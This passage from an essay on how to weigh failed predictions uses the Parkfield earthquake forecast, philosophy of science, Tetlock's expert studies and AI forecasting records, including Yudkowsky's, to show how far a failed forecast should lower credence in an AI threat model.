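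Even with measured inputs, the forecast was far too early, so the error was in the rule that a fault breaks again once it has regained the strain it lost last time. A related rule, that a longer wait produces a larger earthquake, also failed. After 38 years, the earthquake should have been larger than the magnitude 6.0 that occurred, and the slow slip that followed did not make up the difference.

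Seismologists also tried to explain the delay in other ways. A large earthquake at nearby Coalinga in 1983 had changed the stress on the fault, and Bakun and Lindh wrote in 1985 that nobody knew how this would affect the timing. Later calculations put the resulting delay at up to a few years, which was too short to explain the missed forecast. Another group proposed that the great earthquakes of 1857 and 1906 were still affecting Parkfield and should make the intervals between earthquakes there grow longer. That fits the last two intervals, of 32 and 38 years, but not the 12-year interval before them. Harris and Arrowsmith add that the idea may still work if one counts other earthquakes in the region.

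The miss did not discredit the claim that the Parkfield section would break again in a moderate earthquake. That claim was enough to justify keeping the instruments running after 1993, and they made the 2004 earthquake the best recorded in the world up to then. But the claim was much weaker than the one the council had approved. Even if earthquakes struck Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of at least one between August 1985 and September 2004 would have been almost 60%. The 2004 earthquake therefore did little to show that Bakun and Lindh had understood its timing.

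### The argument among seismologists

The forecast had critics before its deadline passed. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991), Savage objected that it depended on an ad hoc explanation of the 1934 earthquake. He thought a less contrived forecast would have given a probability of about 60%, plus or minus 20 points, for 1985 to 1993. In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993), he added that everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake had not yet happened, so a proper 95% window would have closed in October 1991. He wrote that even if the earthquake came soon, simpler hypotheses would explain it better.

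Bakun and Lindh had qualified their headline forecast in their notes. They warned that the 95% interval meant very little because it was based on so few earthquakes, and they mentioned another method that gave a 67% chance of the earthquake happening by the spring of 1993. If earthquakes were assumed to occur at random times, the chance was 31%.

The miss should count much more against regular recurrence if the theory implied a 95% chance of an earthquake rather than 67%. Suppose someone in 1985 considered regular recurrence and random timing equally likely. If regular recurrence made the earthquake 95% likely, the miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.69, and her credence in regular recurrence falls from 50% to about 7%. If it made the earthquake only 67% likely, her credence falls to about 32%. The council approved the 95% figure, so readers who knew only that figure had good reason to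 lose more confidence in the theory.

The 2004 earthquake did not settle the argument. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argued that it was not simply the predicted event arriving late, because it differed in character from the forecast and could also have been expected under a simple null hypothesis. They thought the forecast had been too vague to be a proper prediction, and they complained that newer versions of the theory have more adjustable parameters and are harder to falsify. In *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, Kagan (1997) had already asked whether Parkfield looked regular only because researchers had picked it out of a large catalogue of earthquakes.

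CISN agreed that the predicted timing was wrong, but said that intervals between such earthquakes typically vary a good deal and that the earthquake was not late by the models of 2004. That describes those models fairly, but a model that allows so much variation could not have justified 95% confidence that the earthquake would come before 1993.

Rubinstein et al. (2012) reject both the rule about dates and the rule about sizes, but they also note that purely random timing is the only standard statistical model that researchers can rule out for most repeating sequences. Earthquakes on a fault may recur somewhat regularly, but not regularly enough for a forecaster to name a year.

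### What made the separation possible

In both cases the forecasters had written down their inputs. Hausfather and colleagues could use an early paper only if it gave future CO2 concentrations as well as temperatures, because they needed both to correct the forecast. Bakun and Lindh stated their rate of loading and the amount of slip, and disclosed that they had left out the 1934 earthquake.

Both mechanisms also related one quantity to another numerically, in degrees per watt for climate and years per centimetre for earthquakes. Researchers could measure the parts without assuming that the forecast was right. Hausfather and colleagues had five temperature records and a thousand estimates of how forcing had changed, and the Parkfield researchers had laser and satellite surveys of the ground.

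The power claim in the running example could partly meet these conditions, since a forecaster can record how much computing power she expects and what she thinks it will achieve. (A later section covers regraded AI forecasts.) The goals and oversight claims are much further from meeting the conditions. Forecasters can't rerun the goals claim, for example, because nobody has a tested formula that turns a measured input into the chance that an AI system's goals endanger people.

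### Correcting in only one direction

The easiest way to misuse the method is to correct only the inputs that make the forecast look better. Suppose a forecaster's rule is that the longest task an AI system can manage doubles whenever computing power doubles. The limit is 20 hours in 2026. She expects computing power to double three times by the end of 2028 and assumes that training methods will stay the same, so she predicts 160 hours, or about a month's work. A chip shortage allows only one doubling, and the system manages 40 hours, which is exactly what her rule gives with the true figure for computing power.

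But suppose engineers also found better training methods worth two more doublings. With both corrections, the rule gives 160 hours again, four times what the system achieved. An advocate who corrects only for the shortage will keep a rule that has failed.

The same thing can happen when someone corrects only the failures. If Hausfather and colleagues had adjusted only the seven projections that missed, they would have reported 15 matches instead of 14 and never noticed the cancelling errors in Mitchell's projection. Instead, they applied one formula to all 17, used other researchers' forcing estimates, and published their code. These precautions were especially important because one team member, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model.

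Anyone who cited the Coalinga earthquake as a cause of the delay at Parkfield also had to count three smaller earthquakes between 1992 and 1994, which probably pushed the fault back towards breaking. A forecaster can guard against counting only the events that excuse a failed forecast by listing in advance which inputs she will correct and whose measurements she will use, and by rerunning her successful forecasts as well as her failed ones.

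Correcting a forecast for wrong inputs can mislead when the real inputs are far from the expected ones. Hansen's group ran the same model on three scenarios, so the physics should have passed in all of them or failed in all of them, but it passed in only two. The third scenario assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000. It failed because oceans keep warming for years after forcing levels off, so a simple ratio of warming to forcing no longer describes the physics well.

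An input may also depend on part of the mechanism being tested. The amount of CO2 in the air depends on how much people emit and how much the oceans and forests absorb. A scientist who replaces a projected concentration with the measured one removes any error about absorption along with the error about emissions, even though absorption is part of the physical climate system. To test absorption too, she would have to start from emissions and have the model calculate the concentration.

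## Which revisions after a failed prediction are justified

Replacing a wrong input with the measured value leaves a forecaster's theory unchanged. After most failed predictions, though, an advocate changes the threat model itself by adding, dropping or rewording a claim. Because he designs the new version to fit the failure, the fit alone is no evidence that the new version is true. A forecaster also has to ask what else the revision implies, and whether the threat model had enough support before the failure to justify revising it instead of rejecting it.

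### Progressive and degenerating revisions

Lakatos judged a revised theory by comparing it with the version it replaced. A revision is theoretically progressive if the new version has more empirical content, meaning it forbids more observable events. It is also empirically progressive if scientists later confirm some of the extra content. A revision that only accommodates the failure is degenerating. The clearest example is reinterpreting a theory's words to remove a contradiction, so that the theory forbids less than before.

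Le Verrier explained the orbit of Uranus by adding an unseen planet and calculating where it would be. The new version ruled out an empty patch of sky at that position, which the old version had allowed. Astronomers looked there and found Neptune, so the revision was progressive in both senses. Proposing the planet Vulcan also added a new prediction, but observations never confirmed it.

Lakatos required every revision to add content, but he required confirmation only now and then, so that scientists could keep a research programme through a run of failed searches. He also let them leave a failure unexplained, provided they kept treating it as a problem to solve. By this standard, an advocate may say "I don't know why the project failed". That answer is better than an invented reason that nobody can check, but the advocate still has to lower his credence.

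Lakatos's rule that scientists should not eliminate a theory until they have a better one suits threat models badly. A physicist who gives up Newton's theory needs another way to calculate orbits, but a government that stops believing in a threat doesn't need a rival account of catastrophe, since the alternative may simply be that the harm won't happen. Sceptics can lower their credence without a complete theory of AI development, but they have to say how probable the prediction's failure was on their own view, because the likelihood ratio depends on it.

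### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, saw that the standard sets no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so ordering scientists to abandon it may end work on a good theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if Lakatos told scientists and funding bodies to drop degenerating programmes, he would repeat the mistake he had criticized in Popper, but if he gave no advice, his standard would hardly differ from "anything goes".

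Lakatos chose to appraise research programmes without giving advice. He thought scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they openly admitted its failures. The encyclopedia compares this to a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest them. It finds no developed answer to this problem in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend and considers it still open.

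A low appraisal of a threat model can be useful even if it doesn't settle whether people should abandon the model. Lenders can still lend to someone with a bad credit rating, but they charge more. Similarly, people who share a low opinion of a threat model can reasonably act on it in different ways. A researcher may devote her career to the model, a foundation may fund it as one project in twenty, and a government may refuse to base an expensive ban on it. None of them has declared the model false, so they can all return to it if it recovers. There is also a reason for a few people to keep working on it, because if everyone stopped, nobody would find the evidence for a recovery.

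No general rule could have determined how long Newtonians should search for Vulcan. But a forecaster who revises a threat model can set a deadline by naming the year by which the revision should have produced a confirmed prediction, and critics can hold him to it. Science-Education-Research's *A Model of Science* similarly argues that a new programme deserves patience, because its supporters may need considerable time to develop models good enough to test, but that they cannot set inconvenient evidence aside forever.

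### Meehl's conditions

*Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1990 paper of the same name, reports that a theory is worth defending if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. The defender should then change only parts outside the theory's core, derive the changes from the core, and end up with something new to test.

Meehl also gave credit for near misses. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an AI system will score between 40% and 50% on a test, and it scores 52%. Her prediction is false, but if every score from 0% to 100% was equally likely on rival views, the chance of a score that close to the middle of her range was only about 14%. She deserves more credit than someone who correctly predicted a score above zero. Later measurements of the Einstein–de Haas effect differed from the predicted size by a factor of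 two, which was a near miss of this kind.

Newton's work is an example of deriving a change from the core. According to Lakatos, Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed sun. His third law forbids a fixed sun, so he let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity. He later gave the planets size, and then let them pull on one another. He made the first change because his theory required it, though no observation had contradicted it. A forecaster can do something similar by publishing a list of the simplifications she intends to remove. If she wrote in 2026 that her first version ignored limits on chip supply, adding those limits in 2029 looks much less like an excuse.

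Meehl's demand for a record of success is easier to reconcile with patience towards new programmes, which have no record yet, if we separate whether an idea is worth researching from how much to believe it. A young threat model with no successes may be worth several years of someone's work, but its advocate can't ask others to keep their credence steady when its first prediction fails. The goals claim is in this position.

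### Predictions made in advance and fits made afterwards

A prediction made in advance usually counts for more than a fit made afterwards, because its author could not adjust the theory to the result. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results, all equally likely if a certain theory is false. If the theory allows only one of them, that result is ten times as probable when the theory is true as when it is false. But if the theory has a setting that its author can adjust afterwards to match any of the ten results, he will find a match whether the theory is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

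Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium thought to carry light through space. Gershman describes how FitzGerald and Lorentz defended the ether theory by proposing electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce this result. Popper complained that their hypothesis merely restored agreement between theory and experiment.

When a fact was discovered matters less if nobody used it to build the theory. Astronomers had known about the shift in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, so Lakatos's original standard did not count it as a new prediction. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts as new if the core of the programme was not designed to explain it and no rival predicts it. Einstein had built general relativity to solve other problems, and the correct figure for Mercury followed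 as a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Zahar's amendment an improvement, though it says some readers may find it suspiciously ad hoc.

Publishing a prediction early doesn't make it good evidence for a threat model if the prediction was nearly certain anyway. Early publication also adds little if the forecaster published forty predictions and now mentions only the three that succeeded. But few forecasters can prove which facts they had in mind when they built a threat model, so publishing in advance is the simplest way to show that they did not fit the model to the outcome.

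### What experts say when they have been wrong

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic trends, and he studied how they reacted when their forecasts failed. The project ran for almost 20 years because he had to wait for the outcomes (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

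On some questions, such as the future of the Soviet Union in 1988, Tetlock asked experts how probable various outcomes were if their own view of the situation was right, and if a rival view was right. Those estimates give a likelihood ratio, which determines how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome is known. When Tetlock interviewed the experts again afterwards, those whose forecasts had failed had generally changed their minds much less than Bayes' rule required. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists "off on timing", "close call" and "bad luck" among their justifications.

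The table gives seven defences that Tetlock described, together with the evidence that would make each one legitimate.

| Defence | What the forecaster says | What would make it legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | "I predicted it only if the company doubled its computing power." | She stated the condition beforehand, and records show that the company did not meet it |
| Outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen the war." | The shock was large enough to cause the failure, and it upset similar forecasts that rested on other theories |
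| Almost right | "It very nearly happened." | Documents or measurements show how close it came, and rival views made such a close call unlikely |
| Off on timing | "It will still happen." | The expected earlier steps have occurred in order, but late |
| Bad luck | "I gave it an 80% chance, and the other 20% came up." | Across many forecasts, about 80% of the events to which she gave an 80% chance happened |
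| The right mistake | "It was better to be too worried than not worried enough." | She compared the costs of the two errors beforehand |
| Unpredictable world | "Politics is too chaotic to forecast." | Her original probabilities were already cautious, and nobody else did reliably better |

The last two defences are weaker than they seem. If overestimating a danger was the less harmful mistake, that justifies the precautions the forecaster recommended, but her probability was still too high. If she says that events are unpredictable, she has to apply this to her next forecast too, so she can't assign another probability of 90%.

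Forecasters who count some of their failed predictions as almost right should also ask which of their successes were almost wrong, or they will overrate their own views. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and failed within days. Someone who had predicted in 1988 that hardliners would still control the country could say that the coup nearly proved him right. But if so, those who had predicted the Communist Party's fall were nearly wrong and should claim less credit.

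The explanation that a forecast was only "off on timing" deserves the most care, because nearly everyone who defends a threat model with specific dates will need it at some point. Suppose a forecaster expected AI systems to complete week-long software projects in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. If the week-long projects arrived in 2028 and the month-long ones didn't, a delay of about a year explains both misses, and she can predict month-long projects by the end of 2029. If neither arrived by the end of 2028, she has no evidence that progress is merely late, because a complete halt would look the same.

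The forecaster also needs an explanation for the delay that holds up when checked. At Parkfield, ground surveys ruled out the obvious explanation, that strain had built up too slowly. Even with a good explanation, she should lower her probability that the event will ever happen by the amount her original distribution implied.

### The flood that did not come

Tetlock's experts mostly kept their views after a failure. A famous study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter claimed that failure can make believers even more committed. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, all posing as believers.

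*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, and that Martin then received a message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. Members who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that committed believers who have one another's support may hold on to a refuted belief and try harder to convert others. Festinger developed the idea into the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

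*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed papers to argue that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that the book's authors knew it. Kelly's evidence that Martin's group sought converts before her prophecy failed is strong, since much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. The book says that none of the fifty or more recipients of an August letter published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Martin's followers also planned a book of her teachings and pressed visiting teenagers to believe. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots. The book counts this among its examples of the group's limited efforts to find converts, but treats a similar conversation on 18 December as proof of an energetic campaign.

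The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked her first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened when Riecken returned and started writing, and the message about the cancelled flood followed, but nobody can know what she would have written without him.

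Kelly's evidence that the believers gave up quickly is weaker. He accepts that they acted for several days as if the new message were true, and he found no record that Charles and Lillian Laughead, Martin's most important followers, ever formally recanted. He relies partly on the lack of later defenses. For example, none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prophecy, although they would have reached readers who believed in her powers. He also quotes Charles Laughead's suggestion that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backing down, but it is also a clear example of rescuing a prediction by reinterpreting its words.

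Martin and the Laugheads dropped their prediction for a specific date but kept believing in messages from aliens. An advocate does the same when he says that his threat model still holds after a missed date. The believers' persistence looks unreasonable because they had no good evidence for the aliens in the first place.

Studies of other groups mostly did not find the reported growth in recruiting. Kelly cites a study of Pentecostals whose failed prophecy did not lead them to seek converts, a study of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses in which efforts to convert people suffered. The Witnesses still survived, so failure does not always destroy a movement. Kelly adds that surveys of failed prophecy overstate how often groups survive, because groups that collapse leave less for scholars to study. He says that of five groups one influential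 review cites as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many members, and the fate of another can't be verified.

*When Prophecy Fails* is poor evidence that advocates who keep their views after a failed forecast do so to relieve psychological discomfort, so critics shouldn't cite it as proof. Some advocates may keep their views for that reason, but they can also have good reasons to keep them.

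### When resistance is rational

Gershman argues that a reasoner can resist contrary evidence by following Bayes' rule, without any motive to protect a belief. She needs a strong prior belief in the central hypothesis and the consistency assumption from the section on Bayes' rule, that some other auxiliary hypothesis made the failure nearly certain. She can then blame the failure mostly on the auxiliary hypothesis she started with.

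That assumption depends on two others. Sparsity means that only a few auxiliary hypotheses have much probability, so when an observation rules out most of them, their probability shifts to the rest. Determinism means that a cause nearly always produces its effect, so a surprise must have a specific explanation and can't be attributed to chance. Gershman cites evidence that people think this way. When experimenters showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time, the children inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

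He is explaining how people think, and expressly leaves aside whether the Bayesian analysis is the right standard. Valid reasoning can also lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose a follower was 99.9% sure that Martin's messages were genuine, and thought there was a 1% chance that the flood would be called off if they were. When no flood came, her odds fell from 999:1 to about 10:1, so she should still have been 91% sure. She updated correctly, but she was wrong to be 99.9% sure at the start.

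Few threat models satisfy Gershman's assumptions. A central claim that starts at 30% or 50% isn't strongly believed, and AI development can miss a deadline through many small delays, none of which made the failure certain. Even when Gershman's assumptions hold, repeated failures should lower confidence in the central claim. Suppose a forecaster starts 90% confident in a central claim and then sees three predictions fail in a row. Each prediction was certain to succeed if both the central claim and a different, independent auxiliary assumption were true, and certain to fail otherwise. If she was 60% confident in each auxiliary assumption before the failure, her credence in the central claim drops to 78%, then 59%, then 37%. After the third failure she should think the claim is probably false, even if each excuse sounds as good as the last.

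Gershman uses "ad hoc" more broadly than most critics do. He applies it to any auxiliary hypothesis that has a low prior probability but would make the observation very likely, and he counts Neptune as a classic example. On his account, only the prior and the likelihood determine whether such a hypothesis is good or bad. An ad hoc revision in the narrower sense, with no independent support and no new testable consequence, has a low prior probability and offers no way to raise it.

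### Two revisions of the same forecast

Suppose 2028 ends and company A's system has not completed its month-long project. With the figures used earlier, the forecaster's credence in the power claim falls from 50% to 34%. Two advocates then revise their threat models.

One forecaster says a chip shortage held company A back. He points out that company B received all the chips it ordered, and predicts that B's system will complete a month-long project by the end of 2029. The other says company A's system already has the ability but shows it only under the right conditions, which he does not describe.

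Both revisions explain the failure. The forecaster had always thought a shortage was the most likely thing to go wrong, so she assigns it half of her remaining 34%. She gives the hidden ability 2% because no independent evidence supports it. She also has to estimate company B's chance of success under each hypothesis. For the hidden ability she can only guess 50%, because its advocate won't commit to a prediction.

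| Hypothesis | Credence at the end of 2028 | Chance that B succeeds in 2029 | Credence if B succeeds | Credence if B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power claim true, shortage to blame | 17% | 90% | 50% | 2% |
| Power claim true, ability hidden | 2% | 50% | 3% | 1% |
| Power claim true, some other cause | 15% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Power claim false | 66% | 15% | 32% | 81% |

The shortage revision is theoretically progressive as soon as the advocate states it, because it rules out a failure by company B that his old version allowed. If B succeeds, the revision becomes empirically progressive as well, and the forecaster's credence in the power claim as a whole rises to about 68%. If B fails, the shortage explanation is nearly refuted, and her credence in the power claim drops to 19%, which is the starting point for any further revision.

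Either outcome barely changes the credibility of the hidden-ability revision, because its advocate can attribute a success to the right conditions and a failure to the wrong ones. He could make the revision progressive by naming the conditions, letting independent engineers create them, and predicting that company A's existing system will then finish the project by a stated date.

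## What a forecaster's record says about a threat model

A failed prediction can be a reason to trust a forecaster less and, separately, a reason to believe his argument less. Distrusting the forecaster justifies doubting his argument only in some circumstances. Many people would have rejected the hidden-ability story sooner because of who proposed it. If its advocate had often been wrong before, they might have dismissed both his excuse and his whole threat model.

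### When distrust should carry over

Suppose a reader has 10% credence in a threat model and then learns that a well-known forecaster believes it. She thinks he is four times as likely to endorse a true threat model as a false one, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9 and her credence to 31%. Later she discovers that most of his past predictions failed, and decides that he is only 1.5 times as likely to endorse a true threat model as a false one. Her credence should drop to 14%, losing most of the earlier increase, because she had accepted the argument on trust.

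Another reader reached 31% by checking the evidence and reasoning himself. The forecaster's endorsement gave him almost no new information, so the forecaster's bad record should barely change his estimate.

A failed prediction should also reduce trust in a threat model when both rely on the same reasoning. For example, a trend in computing power might support both the predicted date of a technology and the claim about how powerful it will be. The failure then weakens the argument even for someone who never trusted the forecaster. A reader who has checked the argument can ignore an unrelated mistake, such as a wrong election forecast.

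Most readers have checked some steps and trusted others. Someone may see for herself that companies want AI systems that favour their owners, but take a researcher's word for how well current tests detect dangerous goals. If the researcher proves unreliable, she should lower her credence in the oversight claim and leave the goals claim alone. (This is the Newstein effect from the section on Bayes' rule, limited to the claims that depend on the witness.)

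### What counts as a record

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the blogger Jotto999 imagines a financial pundit who keeps saying a recession may be coming but nobody can know when, and who takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 asks instead for forecasts registered in advance, with probabilities, clear enough for people to agree on the outcome and numerous enough to rule out luck.

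The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of ten independent events, and eight of them happen. That result is only about 2.5 times more likely if events she rates at 80% happen 80% of the time than if they happen 60% of the time. If 40 out of 50 happen, the ratio is about 97. Few people who write about catastrophic risk have made fifty forecasts that anyone could score.

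### The 2022 tournament

A large forecasting tournament gives some evidence on whether people who forecast the near future well also agree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) summarizes the results. From June to October 2022, the institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Some participants were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. By mid-2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

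Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

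The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither those who expect a catastrophe nor those who don't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging long-run risk. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to compare with anything else. People were also scored on questions such as the price of hydrogen, and their accuracy on those may be a poor guide to their judgement of AI.

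### Four questions about AI

The two groups differed more on AI. Both underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to each of four results that occurred, and the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
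| Score reached on MMLU, a set of school and university exams | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the right picture of AI would now be more than 98% sure that the experts have it.

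That is far too confident, because multiplying the ratios treats the four results as independent. If AI improves quickly at competition mathematics, it will probably do well at the olympiad too. Suppose both groups expected AI progress to be either fast or slow, each result had a 70% chance if progress was fast and a 3% chance if it was slow, and nothing else linked the results. Their average probabilities then imply that the experts gave fast progress about a 32% chance and the superforecasters about 10%. All four results together are only about 3.2 times as probable on the experts' view, so someone who started at even odds between the two views should be 76% sure of the experts' view. The first result already shows that progress is probably fast, so the other three add little.

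The true ratio depends on how closely each group thought the results were linked, which the published averages don't show. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* calls correlated questions an unsolved problem in measuring forecasting ability and proposes giving them less weight.

The experts may also have had newer information. In July 2022, a language model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, notes that the superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. He suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. Anyone who reads the news can have that advantage, so it is weak evidence of a better understanding of AI.

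However, one late piece of news can't explain a repeated mistake. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year of forecasts that Steinhardt tracked, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Steinhardt is more cautious about the researchers' improvement. His poor opinion of their first-year forecasts came from informal conversations, and he thinks they did better partly because they tried harder once they had to write down numbers.

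Experts may have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters because they understood the subject especially well, or because experts tend to be optimistic about technology and AI happened to advance quickly. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more.

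Even a perfect score on these questions would show only that someone understood how fast AI was improving. In the running example, that bears on the power claim but not on the goals or oversight claims. Suppose, for illustration, that the experts give the power claim 60% and the superforecasters give it 30%. A reader who weights them equally gives it 45%. With the forecaster's usual 50% for the goals claim and 80% for the oversight claim, her credence in the whole threat model is 18%. If the four results are 3.2 times as probable on the experts' view, and she shifts her weights to match, her credence rises to 21%. If she uses the inflated ratio of 65, it still rises only to 24%. (The institute has also looked for near-term questions that would change people's minds about the danger itself, which a later section covers.)

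### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Scores for a group say little about one person, and many people formed their views on AI risk by listening to particular writers. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, criticizes the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did most to develop and popularize concern about the subject. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel took the risk seriously too, but argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. His examples include:

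- **Nanotechnology.** In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
- **His own AI project.** In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- **A sudden takeover.** In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team working in a basement with little computing power. After a few deep insights, it would build an AI that could rewrite its own code, and the AI would take over the world shortly afterwards.

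The first two predictions came due and failed. The third has no date, but Garfinkel thinks later progress counts against it, because huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to that progress, and Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky underrated both. Yudkowsky thinks he did better in the debate than Hanson. There is room to disagree about who won partly because the debate produced so few predictions with dates and probabilities.

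The nanotechnology forecast is weak evidence against an argument about AI because it concerned a different technology. Garfinkel considers it relevant because it was also a confident prediction of imminent doom from a new technology. It therefore matters to anyone who accepted on Yudkowsky's word that doom is nearly certain.

The basement scenario weakens the argument itself more. Garfinkel says that a sudden leap in ability was arguably the central premise of the early case for AI risk. A threat model that requires a small team to make that leap with little computing power has lost support, whoever proposes it. The power claim in the running example doesn't depend on a sudden leap, since AI systems could become extremely powerful gradually. But the oversight claim is harder to defend without one, because gradual progress would give people more chances to catch a dangerous system.

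Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely leave a better impression, which limits what they prove. Anyone who has published for decades will have made some bad predictions, so a critic will find a few even if the writer is a good forecaster. The examples are better evidence against a claim Garfinkel said he kept encountering, that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good.

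A forecaster's failed predictions can't show that his record is worse than other people's. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu avoided choosing his own targets by taking Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checking those whose predictions were old enough to judge. He found that all of them had poor records.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on Garfinkel's post that anyone who breaks new ground should be expected to have a mixed record. He said many researchers have cleaner records only because they have made no large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but suggested correcting for that, for instance by halving his credences, and then giving the corrected view considerable weight. Ngo thought the main reason to defer to someone on such large questions is to learn which ideas deserve attention.

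Garfinkel replied that an original thinker need not be good at assigning probabilities. Someone may be the first to take an idea seriously because he is too confident in general. People also have to act on the probabilities. Shah gave an example from pandemic prevention. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic is worth only a ten-thousandth as much as it would be without AI, but if the chance is 50%, it is worth half as much.

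Ngo answered that people should work out what each overall view recommends and then find a compromise between the recommendations, rather than defer one question at a time. Shah pointed out that the weights still matter, because cutting one view's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money.

Ngo's advice suits a researcher deciding which arguments to study, since a false alarm wastes only some of her reading time. It helps less with setting a government budget, where Garfinkel is right that the difference between 5% and 99% is crucial. But a reader who knows that someone is overconfident still doesn't know the right number. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not adequately supported his conclusion about how much to defer, and said he should have either defended it properly or left it out. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

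### The olympiad forecasts

One of Yudkowsky's disagreements did produce forecasts that people could score. It was with Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who expected AI progress to be smoother than Yudkowsky did. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded that he gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

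On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad under the same time limits as human contestants, without tools or internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved in favour of an AI gold, with Christiano's confirmation.

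The gold medal was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. Had it not been won, the ratio would have been about 1.1 (0.92/0.84) in Christiano's favour. Neither man had expected a gold medal, so the result shows that both were too doubtful, Christiano more so.

Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, readers should double his weight relative to Christiano's. He then moved that to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%, which seems closer to right for predicting AI in general. The doubling comes from comparing two quick guesses about one competition, and someone can guess well about mathematics without having the better theory of AI.

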